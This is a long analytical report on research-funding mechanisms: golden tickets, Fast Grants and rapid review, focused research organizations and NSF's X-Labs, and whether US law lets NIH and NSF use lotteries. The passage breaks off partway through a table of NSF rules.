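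Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes a wider project, paid for by the Villum foundation, on whether the programme leads to more original research. As part of the work on Villum, Aarhus researchers interviewed 24 grant recipients about how they experienced its conditions. A 2026 study by Bloch and colleagues, which Wang cites, used interviews and surveys to study how grantees saw risk. Grantees can explain whether the money let them try something bolder, but not whether a project chosen by one reviewer did better than the runner-up it replaced.

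### What became of the NSF pilot?

There appear to be no published results from a golden-ticket pilot at NSF. In March 2023, Good Science Project's *New Thinking on Peer Review at NIH?* quoted a report that NSF was considering a pilot in which each reviewer could overrule colleagues once per funding cycle. The idea came from NSF's technology directorate. That September, NSF announced a partnership with the think tank IFP to test new ways of reviewing proposals, but did not name the methods.

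NSF's *TIP Pilot Efforts* describes the directorate's pilots as experiments with a hypothesis, a test and an assessment of the outcome, so a completed golden-ticket pilot should have results to report. As of October 2025, Feliciani knew of no public report on the pilot's progress.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) revived the plan, proposing a Metascience Unit that would "trial the use of Golden Tickets". Metascience is the study of how science works. The request presents the trial as future work, which suggests that the 2023 idea had not led to a finished pilot. The same request would cut NSF's funding by 54% (Zhang, 2026).

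In September 2026 NSF announced its metascience office and said in Stone's letter that it would experiment with golden tickets. Stone described the agency's new direction as consistent with the White House research plan in *Science*, Kratsios's (2026) report to the president. Zhang (2026) reports in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* that some researchers doubt the metascience plan. NSF would also have to keep any golden ticket within the legal limits on how a public agency awards money.

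### Favouritism, lobbying and weak projects

One objection to golden tickets is that a reviewer could use one to help a friend. The ticket could let a biased reviewer fund the proposal alone, whereas on an ordinary panel of three, scoring it 5 instead of 3 would raise its average by only 0.67.

Villum's rules make this difficult. The reviewers work abroad and don't see applicants' names, and the review sheet asks whether the proposal reveals the applicant or institution. Applicants normally may not cite their own papers. A specialist may still recognize an applicant by a distinctive method. A funder can ask reviewers to withdraw from any proposal if they think they know who wrote it, as New Zealand's health research funder did for its Explorer Grants.

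Conflicts of interest can also involve ideas. A reviewer may back a proposal because it would support their own theory, even without knowing who wrote it. These conflicts are harder to prevent because the reviewer best able to see an obscure idea's promise may be one of the few already committed to it. The funder could exclude such specialists and lose their knowledge, or let them vote and ask them to declare the connection.

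Applicants might also lobby reviewers, since they would need to persuade only one. Three members of a sub-panel read each proposal, so an applicant who won over one member of a seven-person sub-panel would have a 43% chance of being reviewed by that person. In a sub-panel of three, the chance would be 100%. Larger sub-panels therefore give some protection, as does keeping reviewers' names secret until the awards are made. An applicant who lobbied a Villum reviewer would also have to reveal which anonymous proposal was theirs, and an honest reviewer could report this. The ban on contact between reviewers makes it harder for them to trade votes.

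Even an honest reviewer may champion weak work, perhaps after missing a flaw that the other two spotted. Because reviewers at Villum don't talk, the supporter never hears about the flaw. A funder could let the other reviewers point out factual errors before it honours a ticket, while making clear that a lack of enthusiasm is not a reason to block the proposal. This would restore some of the error-checking that panels do well, but it might also restore their caution.

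There are so few tickets that mistakes can waste only a limited amount of money, and the risk may be worth taking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical runner-up produces results worth 10, while a project funded by ticket usually produces results worth 5 but occasionally produces a breakthrough worth 200. On average, the ticket does better than funding the runner-up if the chance of a breakthrough is above 2.6%, since (10 − 5) / (200 − 5) = 0.026. At that rate, 13 ticketed projects a year would produce one breakthrough about every three years, so in most years the tickets would look like a mistake.

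### Written reasons and later tracking

Villum reviewers must already write a comment when they use their vote. Feliciani recommends asking them to explain why they expect the proposal to be turned down and why the funder should support it anyway. Having to explain the first discourages reviewers from using a ticket on a proposal that would be funded without it. The second explanation gives the funder something to check for bias, though a reviewer who writes well could still make a bad choice sound justified.

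Feliciani also suggests ways to judge whether a scheme is working, starting with whether reviewers use their tickets and whether the proposals they choose would otherwise have gone unfunded. A funder can check both in one round if it records every reviewer's scores and calculates the ranking with and without the tickets. Villum Fonden, which has run the programme since 2017, should have the data to do this for past rounds.

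Finding out whether the tickets lead to better research is much harder. Wang suggests comparing them with other ways of spending the same money, and deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. The natural comparison is with the runners-up that the ticketed proposals displaced. To make it fair, a funder could identify the ticketed proposals that fell below the funding line, fund a random half of them and give the remaining money to runners-up.

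Reviewers would have to accept that their vote gave a proposal only an even chance. With 13 such proposals a year, a trial would take ten years to produce about 65 ticketed projects and 65 runners-up. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is large for a choice between two sets of proposals. It would probably miss a modest benefit, and a rare breakthrough could easily end up in either group by chance. Several funders would need to pool their results to get a clearer answer.

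## What did Fast Grants show about deciding in days?

Fast Grants, a privately funded programme for COVID-19 research, showed in 2020 that a small team could sort through thousands of applications and make its first awards within 48 hours. As with a golden ticket, a proposal could win funding if one or two reviewers were enthusiastic about it. There is much less evidence from the programme on whether quick decisions lead to better research, because it had no comparison group and its founders supplied the main figures on its results.

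### From a phone call to 260 grants

The idea for Fast Grants came from a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to Fortune (2023). They worried that NIH was too slow to get emergency money to virologists, many of whom were waiting to hear whether they could redirect existing grants. A year later, they and Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley, looked back on the programme in *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, an essay on the website of the venture capital firm a16z.

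The first call opened on 7 April. The founders designed a form that would take less than half an hour to complete, and aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay a few days later. The programme's web page, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, sets out the rules. Applicants had to be lead scientists at an academic institution who were already working on a project that could help within six months and needed more money to finish it. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Winners could spend the money on any COVID-19 research, but had to post their papers as preprints and send monthly updates, which could be a single paragraph.

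The founders expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 within a week and more than 6,000 in total. They raised over $50 million during 2020 and made more than 260 grants, which gives a success rate of about 4% and an average grant of roughly $190,000.

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read the applications. Each worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, for a total of 400 to 800 hours, or an average of four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read each winning application, so the rejected ones probably got less time than the average.

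The team made more than 130 grants on the 48-hour schedule. For the second call, in July, it gave itself 14 days to decide, because many of the obvious projects had already started and the newer proposals needed closer study.

### What recipients told their funder

The founders asked recipients how much the grant had accelerated their work. Of those who responded, 64% said the work would not have happened without it, and 32% said "a few months". On research funding in general, 57% said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications. If they could spend their existing funding without constraints, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot", 81% said they would become more ambitious, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

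The essay gives neither the number of people who replied nor the response rate. If half the recipients answered, and none of the others had depended on the grant, the true share of projects that needed it would be 32% instead of 64%.

Recipients also can't know what money they would have found later, and they have reasons to speak well of a funder that has just helped them. In Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, about half of the unfunded applicants who looked for money elsewhere found it. The founders of Fast Grants accept that most of their recipients might have raised the money eventually.

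The answers about time and freedom depend less on gratitude, but they come from an unusual group of laboratory heads who were short of money in a crisis. The US professors in Myers's broader survey expected to spend much less of their time raising funds. The finding that 78% would change their research is also better evidence about restrictions on grants than about slow decisions, because how quickly a funder decides doesn't determine how many restrictions it attaches.

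### Which results would have come anyway?

The best-known project is SalivaDirect, in which a Yale team showed that saliva tests for COVID-19 could work as well as nasal swabs, which were scarce. The team had failed to get timely funding from its own school of public health, so the grant probably did bring the work forward. The founders also say they helped US laboratories increase their sequencing of virus samples about sixfold around the start of 2021 and kept Addgene, a non-profit that supplies materials to biology laboratories, running through the lockdowns.

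By mid-2021 about 356 papers had credited Fast Grants, but a credit doesn't mean the grant made the paper possible. One of the most cited papers mapped how the virus's proteins interact with human ones and identified 69 compounds that might interfere. Its abstract puts worldwide infections at 2.3 million, a total reached around 19 April 2020, less than two weeks after the first call opened. Most of that work must have been done before any grant arrived. The eligibility rules made such cases likely, since every applicant already had a project under way.

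The founders funded a number of US trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, mainly because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them.

The founders of Fast Grants estimate that the programme brought some important work forward by perhaps six months, but they say it did not change the timeline for vaccines. It was also small compared with public funding. *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted 2,401 NIH grants worth $4.2 billion in 2020 and 2021.

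### Public money can move quickly too

Public agencies had made fast awards before. During the SARS outbreak, Canada's health research funder approved four of 18 applications within ten days of submission, according to *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research*.

In 2020 the UK began funding COVID-19 research earlier than Fast Grants did. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* (Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the effort from inside the Medical Research Council, which helped to run it. The first emergency call opened on 4 February and closed nine days later, and reviewers assessed its 58 applications on 2 March. That call and a second one supported 26 projects. Early funding included £2.6 million for the Oxford vaccine and support for RECOVERY, a large trial of treatments for hospital patients.

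A rolling call then ran from the end of March to the end of June, with weekly panels and a target of ten days from submission to decision. It funded 52 of about 650 applications, although it had money for more. Chinnery and colleagues suspect that the short form encouraged weaker submissions, and they noticed researchers trying to make existing work fit the call to get quick funding. The pace also put considerable strain on the staff.

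UKRI commissioned an outside evaluation of its whole pandemic programme, which covered 1,194 awards worth £501 million. *Impact evaluation of UKRI’s R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023) found that 70% of surveyed award holders had achieved results faster than in their earlier projects. About 25% still named delays before the award or the project's start as a major problem. The survey again covered only winners, and everyone was working faster that year. The evaluation gives much of the credit to networks and research centres that already existed. The Oxford vaccine, for example, built on years of work on a related coronavirus.

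### What is three months worth?

The RECOVERY trial found in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. By one estimate, the drug had saved a million people worldwide by March 2021, or roughly 110,000 a month, so even a short delay in funding the trial could have led to many more deaths.

Most research is less urgent than pandemic research. If society values a benefit 5% less for each year it has to wait, a three-month delay reduces a project's value by only about 1.2%. A slower review is then worthwhile if it makes the funded projects just over 1% more valuable. But if a result is useful for only the next 12 months, as with some pandemic research, it loses a quarter of its value in the same delay, and the projects funded after a slower review would have to be a third more valuable to make up for it.

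This calculation leaves out some harms of waiting, such as losing researchers who leave when their contracts run out. It also assumes that a funder has to choose between speed and careful review, which is often untrue, because a proposal can spend most of the months before a decision waiting in a queue rather than being read.

### Faster decisions without an emergency

AusHSI, an Australian funder of health services research, sped up its decisions in 2012 without the pressure of a crisis. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes its first four rounds. Applicants wrote at most 1,200 words, two committee members read each proposal, and the best applicants came for an interview. AusHSI funded 21 of 228 eligible proposals and announced every decision within eight weeks. Reviewers spent an average of 36 minutes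 on each proposal before the committee met.

Applicants to AusHSI spent about seven days on a proposal, compared with 34 days for Australia's main health research funder. AusHSI's grants were smaller, at most AU$80,000, which may explain part of the gap. The study did not measure the quality of the funded research.

To save time, the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, piloted distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. UKRI (2025) chose an AI fellowship scheme for the trial partly because the field was moving fast and had few established experts. Funders offering rapid grants for AI safety may face the same difficulty.

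The pilot cut the time to a decision by about three months, or 53–65%, compared with typical UKRI calls, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Those figures imply a wait of about two months instead of five. The other calls may have differed in size and complexity. But Dementia Researcher describes a side-by-side study with a similar result, in which distributed review took six weeks and a panel took 13 to 14.

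| Scheme | Time to a decision | Who judged the proposals | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours, later 14 days | At least three of 20 reviewers for each winner | Yes |
| UK rolling COVID-19 call | 10 days (target) | Weekly expert panels | Yes |
| AusHSI | 6 to 8 weeks | Two readers, then a committee | No |
| UK distributed review pilot | About two months | Other applicants | No |

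The pilot saved time without reducing the number of reviews. The Metascience Unit found that the reliability of the scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Distributed review makes nine reviewers per application practical because each new applicant is also a new reviewer, but it also gives applicants a reason to mark down their rivals.

UKRI aims to cut its median decision time for proposals on topics that researchers choose themselves from 195 days in 2025–26 to 90 by 2031, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). For calls on set topics, it aims to go from 127 days to 60, roughly what the pilot achieved. From October 2026, UKRI is extending distributed review to more of its high-volume calls.

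### What could outlast the emergency?

Fast Grants' speed, short application form and small group of reviewers can each exist without the others, though people tend to praise them as a package. All three benefited from the emergency.

The short form is probably the easiest part of Fast Grants to keep. In the Dutch experiment that RoRI featured, withholding the full proposals made no detectable difference to the rankings. The hurry at Fast Grants may have limited how much applicants polished their applications, and a scored form with a distant deadline would give them time to polish. The British experience suggests that easy forms also bring in more weak proposals.

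In ordinary times, funders could also use a small group of reviewers who don't need to agree, especially for small grants. But their decisions would be noisy, as the low reliability of three reviewers' scores in the UK pilot shows.

Fast Grants ran during an emergency, which a funder can't reproduce. Because of the emergency, donors gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the founders, and reviewers could simply ask whether a project would be cheap and produce results quickly. A panel choosing among projects in basic biology has no such test. Cowen himself described the lesson as one about emergencies when he spoke to Research Money for *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*.

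The founders also write that they mostly "picked the most obvious bets". They funded some speculative work, such as a possible vaccine against all coronaviruses, but the programme was not a test of whether fast review helps ideas that most experts doubt.

Funders could still prepare a fast procedure for the next crisis. Kolarz and colleagues suggest that UKRI consider a permanent emergency programme. The Medical Research Council kept a milder version of its own emergency programme, with a panel that meets every six weeks instead of three times a year and still uses written outside reviews. In the US, NSF staff can make some awards within a month without outside review, as IFP's *To speed scientific progress, do away with funding delays* points out.

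### Reputation, feedback and second looks

Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants worked as a response to the pandemic. But they argue that making fast funding the norm would harm transparency and equity, and would be unlikely to bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency.

A reviewer with only a few minutes for each application may lean on a familiar name. A large share of the grants went to top-20 institutions such as Stanford and MIT. This surprised the founders, who had expected scientists there to have plenty of money already. They say that reputation was not among their formal criteria and that many of these recipients had little or no other funding at the time. Without knowing how many applicants came from these universities, we can't tell whether the reviewers favoured them. But the rule that applicants must already have a COVID-19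 project would have favoured well-equipped laboratories before review began.

The recipients also include Hsu, one of the founders. The programme listed his grant publicly, but the founders don't explain in their essay who decided on it. A public agency would need a clear rule for such cases, even when it had little time.

Short application deadlines can also exclude people. *Practical Steps to Advance Health Equity in Research* reports that a committee at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that many qualified researchers did not apply for its COVID-19 funding because they had too little time. The work it wanted to support required partnerships with the communities most affected. This is a reason to avoid short application windows but not quick decisions, since a funder can keep a call open all year and still answer each applicant within two weeks.

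Feedback is harder to provide at speed. Twenty people with 800 hours between them could not have written useful comments on more than 5,700 rejected applications. An applicant who spent half an hour on a form loses less by getting no explanation than one who spent a month, but still doesn't learn whether the idea was bad or just unlucky. AusHSI, which had far fewer applications, gave written comments to every unsuccessful applicant, and resubmissions made up 35% of its eligible proposals in 2013.

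The last worry is that nobody checks a hasty decision. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their choices, but they did not test this. Separate funders can also back overlapping work. Chinnery and colleagues describe British drug trials that duplicated one another and competed for the same patients until a national panel began to choose which drugs to test. Reviewers who judge each proposal on its own, within days, would struggle to notice these problems.

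A funder that decides in days could make the first grant small and review the project again before paying for more. It could also measure what the extra months of conventional review add. IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) calls for agencies to test fast grants against conventional ones. An inexpensive first step would be to have a small team score a call's proposals in a few days while two ordinary panels review them separately. If the team agreed with each panel about as well as the panels agreed with each other, the longer review would be hard to justify on grounds of consistency, though only the results of the research could show which group had chosen better.

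## When does a focused research organization suit a problem better than a grant?

A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary non-profit whose full-time staff work on one problem, normally for about five years. It suits some problems that an ordinary grant doesn't, however quickly or fairly a funder awards the grant. Mapping which human proteins each approved drug acts on, for example, takes biologists, engineers and programmers years of full-time work together. A university laboratory can rarely keep such a team in place, and a company would struggle to profit from a map it gave away.

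### Where the idea came from

Adam Marblestone, one of the idea's originators, told MIT that he and his colleagues had tried to start several large brain-mapping projects. The experience convinced them that medium-sized teams building scientific infrastructure had no source of support.

*Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) argues that neither universities nor companies have the right incentives to build a tool that takes a team to make and that everyone should be able to use. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages systematic teamwork, while companies reward teamwork but need something to sell.

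One proposal asked the US government to create 16 focused research organizations (FROs) over four years for about $1 billion. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times the funding of a typical academic grant. It would have a chief executive, rent its own premises and pay enough to attract people from industry. The fixed term was meant to stop the organization from drifting away from its goal or continuing out of habit. A funder would renew an FRO only if it expected the extension to achieve as much as the original investment.

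Later versions vary in size. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, by Marblestone, Rodriques and others, suggests $20–100 million over about five years. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) says Convergent looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, 20 people would spend $35 million over five years, or $350,000 per person per year, including equipment.

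### Does the problem fit?

Taken together, these texts suggest five tests:

- **Would a solution help many other researchers?** A cheaper way to measure proteins would. Settling a question that interests one laboratory would not.
- **Does it need a coordinated team for several years?** If a professor and two students could do it, a grant is cheaper.
- **Would a company have trouble making money from it soon?** If not, a start-up could probably raise the money from investors.
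- **Can the team define success in advance?** A tenfold improvement in an instrument's resolution is a usable goal. "Understand memory" is not.
- **Will somebody use the result and look after it?** A working prototype that nobody adopts leaves other researchers where they were.

Finding the cause of a poorly understood disease fails the fourth test, because the first year's results determine what the team should do in the second. A series of grants suits this work better. Once researchers know they need to make a particular measurement ten thousand times, an FRO could build a machine to do it.

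Marblestone and colleagues think most research doesn't need a focused research organization (FRO). They estimate that FROs would suit 100 to 200 missing capabilities across science, and they are looking into newer problems such as controlling AI systems. Their job is to launch FROs, but their estimate is still small compared with the tens of thousands of grants that public agencies award.

### Three organizations and what they have produced

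Convergent had launched ten FROs by July 2026, according to *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026). Correa heads the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the think tank that published the 2020 proposal.

Two of the ten began with a $50 million commitment from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, and the investor Ken Griffin. If they shared it equally, each started with about $25 million. One of them, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI), set out to make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in single cells. By autumn 2025 it could analyse more than 27 times as many samples in parallel, with better quality. Correa describes this as a 27-fold cut in cost, which is true only if every expense, including sample preparation and staff time, falls in proportion. Either way, PTI had made substantial progress but had not yet reached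 its goal.

The other, EvE Bio, is making an open map of how drugs interact with the body. It has released the largest public dataset on how approved small-molecule drugs interact with human receptor proteins. Researchers can use it to look for side effects or new uses of these drugs. The dataset is a clear result, but learning whether it leads to better treatments will take much longer.

Lean FRO develops Lean, a language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Marblestone and colleagues credit the organization with helping Google DeepMind's AI to a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and with enabling Harmonic's system, Aristotle, to perform at gold-medal level in 2025. Several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, also use Lean. But Lean already existed when Convergent identified it as promising,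 so the FRO isn't responsible for everything people have done with it. Lean FRO's five-year mission began in 2023, and mathematicians will still need someone to maintain the software after it ends in 2028.

All these accounts come from Convergent or its supporters. They show that focused research organizations can build useful things, but nobody has compared their output with what the same money would have produced through grants.

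### NSF's version

In December 2025, NSF (2025) asked for comments on a planned scheme called Tech Labs, then worth up to $1 billion, according to FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. NSF launched it as X-Labs on 14 May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. NSF distributes the money through "other transactions", contracts that are neither ordinary grants nor ordinary government purchases and so avoid many of the usual rules.

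The first two topics were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components for connecting quantum systems. In September NSF added AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

The scheme resembles Convergent's model but differs in some important ways, as NSF's call for proposals makes clear:

| | Convergent's FROs | NSF X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
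| Money | $20–50 million in total | Up to $1.5 million to prepare, then up to $50 million a year |
| Duration | 3 to 7 years | 9 to 12 months to prepare, then 2 to 3 years, with possible renewal |
| Main output | Tools, datasets and methods for other researchers | Technologies that go beyond papers and datasets |
| Intended future | A lasting home, public or private | Outside support or a new form, with further NSF money in some cases |

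At the maximum rate, an X-Lab would spend as much in one year as one of Convergent's larger FROs spends in its lifetime. NSF also wants technologies that private investors will eventually take up, so EvE Bio's map, which is a dataset, might not qualify.

An X-Lab must control its own spending, hiring, research and intellectual property. A university can host a team during the preparation phase, but by the main phase the team must be able to make these decisions without a parent institution's approval. An X-Lab's leaders must normally work for it full-time.

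NSF pays only when a team completes a milestone. Reporting milestones, such as quarterly reports, provide regular funding for basic operations. Progress milestones are mainly technical and measurable, and should account for substantially more of the total funding.

Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reported that NSF planned to choose two to four teams per topic for the preparation phase, then continue with one or two. With five topics, that would mean five to ten full-scale labs. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, enough for only three labs at the maximum rate. Five to ten labs funded at once would average $15–30 million a year each, unless NSF spent more in the early years.

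NSF's *Quantum Systems* announcement set a deadline of 24 July 2026 for written proposals. It scheduled the preparation phase to begin in December 2026 and the main phase in September 2027. As of 3 December 2026, NSF's programme page listed no winning teams.

### Somebody still has to choose

An FRO changes what a funder pays for. It doesn't change how the funder decides, and a cautious panel can choose a cautious FRO.

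IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* argues that grant reviewers favour safe proposals that closely resemble past work. Yet an earlier version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, still proposed choosing the labs through competitive review. If reviewers are biased against risk, they may bring that bias to these much larger awards.

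NSF's procedure keeps a good deal of panel review. Teams submit up to eight pages, and the best-rated ones give an oral presentation. Outside experts and federal employees then write individual assessments, which NSF staff use to draw up a ranking. An NSF official makes the final choice and can adjust it to balance the group of winners. The experts don't have to agree, which may help a proposal that divides them, but NSF doesn't specify how its staff should weigh disagreement. The criteria also favour established ideas and people, because they include a technically sound mission and, at the written stage, leaders with a record of success.

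The choice of topics is a screen too. A brilliant proposal outside the five topics can't enter, whatever reviewers might have thought of it.

Rodriques and Marblestone recognised this problem in 2020 and suggested that a programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, could choose the FROs and back projects that experts disagreed about. ARPA-E's programme directors already choose energy projects this way, and their preference for disputed proposals did no clear short-term harm. But a single manager also has blind spots, and with only one or two winners per topic, there may be no other award to make up for them.

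The preparation phase gives NSF some protection against a bad first choice. Funding four teams at $1.5 million each costs $6 million, or 4% of a three-year award at the maximum rate. In Ruiz (2026), *A New Model for Science Funding*, Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, describes the aim as moving NSF "from disbelief to doubt". But NSF's requirements for every team in this phase are mostly plans for governance, budgets, security and intellectual property. The nine months may therefore show whether a team can run an organization together, but not much about whether its technology will work.

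### A few large bets

A typical academic grant is worth $0.5–1.5 million a year, according to the 2020 proposal. An X-Lab funded at the maximum rate therefore uses money that could support 33 to 100 such grants, so its failure would be a much larger loss than the failure of a single grant. Caleb Watney of IFP, who developed the X-Labs idea, acknowledged to Zhang that large awards make it more important to "bet on the right team".

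Splitting the money isn't always safer, though, because a hundred laboratories that each build 1% of an instrument won't produce a working one. For problems that need a large team, the sensible way to spread risk is to fund several teams. If each team had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would be 17% with five teams and 3% with ten. The real risk is higher if the same reviewers choose all the teams and share mistaken beliefs.

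In a *Science* essay summarized by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), the economist Pierre Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but argues that independent institutes with block funding can create new hierarchies and concentrate power and patronage. Grants let scientists move between institutions and seek money from several sources, and they support graduate training.

An FRO that closes on schedule has little time to become entrenched, so this objection applies more to X-Labs, which NSF can renew. On training, IFP replies that laboratories built around students and postdocs lose expertise whenever someone leaves, and that permanent engineers would keep it. That is a good reason to have some organizations of this kind, but it leaves open who would train the next generation if they became common.

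### Does the money come from smaller grants?

Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF cut the 2026 budgets of hundreds of basic research programmes by 20–30% or more, although its overall budget fell by only 3%. Unnamed sources inside and outside NSF suspected that the agency was freeing up money for X-Labs. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World, which found that critics worried mainly about basic research rather than the concept itself.

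Correa rejects the accusation. He says the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate, not from other parts of the agency, and that X-Labs account for only about 2% of NSF's research budget. But van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* that the 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs and that officials expanded the programme and brought forward its launch.

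Settling the dispute requires knowing what share of the research budget the affected programmes make up. If they make up 8%, a 25% cut would free 2% of the budget, enough for X-Labs. If they make up half, the same cut would free 12.5%, and most of the money must have gone elsewhere.

Money spent on a focused research organization is not available for grants. The rebuilding.tech proposal called for funding its labs with money reallocated from NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy. This trade is easier to defend when budgets are growing. In 2026, with fewer new grants on offer, funding even a good X-Lab may leave some researchers without the only funding they could have won.

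### What happens when the term ends?

Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the start for a permanent home, such as a foundation, public body or company. Each FRO also recruits a committee of experts to help others adopt its work. Marblestone and colleagues reported in 2025 that the first FROs were starting to move to permanent homes, so there is little experience with this step.

If a funder pays to build a resource that companies wouldn't build, a company may still be able to take it over, because maintaining a resource can cost far less than creating it. Suppose a database costs $40 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and 200 laboratories would use it. Fees of $5,000 a year each would cover the running costs. To recover the construction costs within ten years as well, the owner would have to charge each laboratory $25,000 a year, and many might stay away.

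This works less well for free software such as Lean, because each user can hope that somebody else will pay for maintenance. A foundation or a group of companies that depend on the software could pay, but they would have to arrange the money before the FRO's staff started looking for other jobs.

A fixed term can also end too soon. An organization a year from success may deserve an extension, but organizations that have failed will probably ask for extensions too. The 2020 test, that an extension should be worth as much as the original investment, would rule out most requests, but someone still has to predict the value of future research.

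### Goals that change

Convergent first modelled its milestones on those of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which writes specific numerical targets into its contracts. Convergent found that teams couldn't predict the right targets years ahead. Its FROs now keep a fixed long-term aim but revise their near-term goals several times a year, and they have set points at which to consider abandoning the project.

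That makes the model usable for problems that are only partly understood. It also makes failure harder to recognize, because a team that misses a target can argue that the target was wrong. Convergent sits on the FROs' boards and tries to hold them to their most important milestones, but it also raises money for them and has a stake in their success.

NSF lets X-Labs renegotiate their milestones too, but the way it pays could discourage risk. If a team could propose either a milestone it had a 90% chance of reaching or a harder one with a 30% chance, and each paid $5 million, the safe milestone would be worth $4.5 million on average and the hard one $1.5 million. NSF would have to pay $15 million for the hard one to make them equal. NSF says it expects good teams to miss some ambitious milestones and that they can still be competitive for renewal. But a lab that misses one doesn't get the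 payment and still has to pay salaries.

A smaller award is a better start when nobody yet knows how to break a question into steps. Marblestone and colleagues want funding that would let a team tackle the first few obstacles and find out whether a full-sized FRO makes sense. They are trying something similar in Britain with ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five won a six-month residency to develop their plans. Marblestone and colleagues expect at least one new FRO to result.

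## Can US science agencies lawfully use lotteries and golden tickets?

US agencies can probably use lotteries to choose among proposals that reviewers have already approved. Golden tickets are harder to use at NIH, where a federal statute forbids funding a proposal unless most of its reviewers recommend it. NSF has more freedom because it writes most of its own review procedure and can change it without new legislation.

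### NIH's majority rule

Under the U.S. Code's *Peer review requirements* (42 U.S.C. §§ 289a and 289a–1), NIH can fund a proposal that is subject to peer review only if a majority of the review group's members and a majority of an advisory council's voting members recommend it for approval. Congress imposed the review group requirement in 1993 and added the advisory council requirement in 2007.

A proposal needs the support of a majority of the whole group, not just of the members who write critiques. In a group of 20, that means 11 supporters. A golden ticket that let one member overrule the other 19 would therefore be illegal.

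But a proposal can be recommended without being ranked highly. The statute doesn't mention scores or a funding line, and it doesn't require NIH to fund recommended proposals in any order. It also refers to priorities that the Secretary of Health and Human Services may set for dividing money among recommended projects. That reference is in a clause about research that officials oppose on ethical grounds, so it doesn't expressly authorize a lottery. It does imply that Congress expected NIH to turn down some recommended projects, and nothing in the two sections stops NIH from choosing among them by lottery.

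On that reading, the main designs would fare as follows:

| Design | Does the statute allow it at NIH? |
|---|---|
| Draw among proposals that both bodies recommended | Apparently yes |
| Golden ticket that moves a recommended proposal up the queue | Apparently yes |
| Golden ticket that funds a proposal without majority support | No |
| Draw with no expert review | No |
| Lottery-first procedure | Unclear |

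The legality of the lottery-first procedure is unclear because, under section 289a, NIH must require peer review of "applications". If a short expression of interest counts as an application, NIH might break the law by discarding it unread.

A ticket that only moves proposals up the queue could help some proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose 12 members of a 20-person group think a proposal is outstanding and eight think it is worthless. The proposal has a majority, but its average score may leave it well below the funding line, and a ticket could lift it. If only six members were enthusiastic and the rest voted against it, it would lack a majority and a ticket couldn't help. An NIH ticket would therefore work like the wild cards in Austria's 1000 Ideas programme rather than Villum Fonden's decisive vote.

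Triage also limits what NIH could do, because its review groups now discuss only about a third of proposals. The rest could enter a draw only if the group voted to recommend them anyway. Voting requirements make fast grants harder too. The statute sets no minimum time for either vote, but NIH would need majorities from two separate bodies within days.

rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* proposes giving a unit for experiments at NIH the power to waive the majority rule, so that it could try golden tickets without asking Congress for permission each time. Congress would first have to grant that power. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggests in the White House report that NIH could randomize which review groups use golden tickets. NIH could run that trial under the present law with the weaker kind of ticket, but would need a change in the law to test one that overrides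 the majority.

### Which rules can NSF change itself?

Congress has given NSF more freedom in how it selects proposals. The American Innovation and Competitiveness Act of 2017 requires the agency to keep evaluating proposals on their intellectual merit and "broader impacts", or benefit to society, but doesn't require a majority of reviewers to support an award. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also directed NSF to consider alternatives to its traditional ways of reviewing and funding research, as NSF noted when it announced its partnership with IFP.

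The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, approves the criteria for choosing projects. NSF decides how many people review a proposal and whether they meet.

| Rule | Source | Who can change it |
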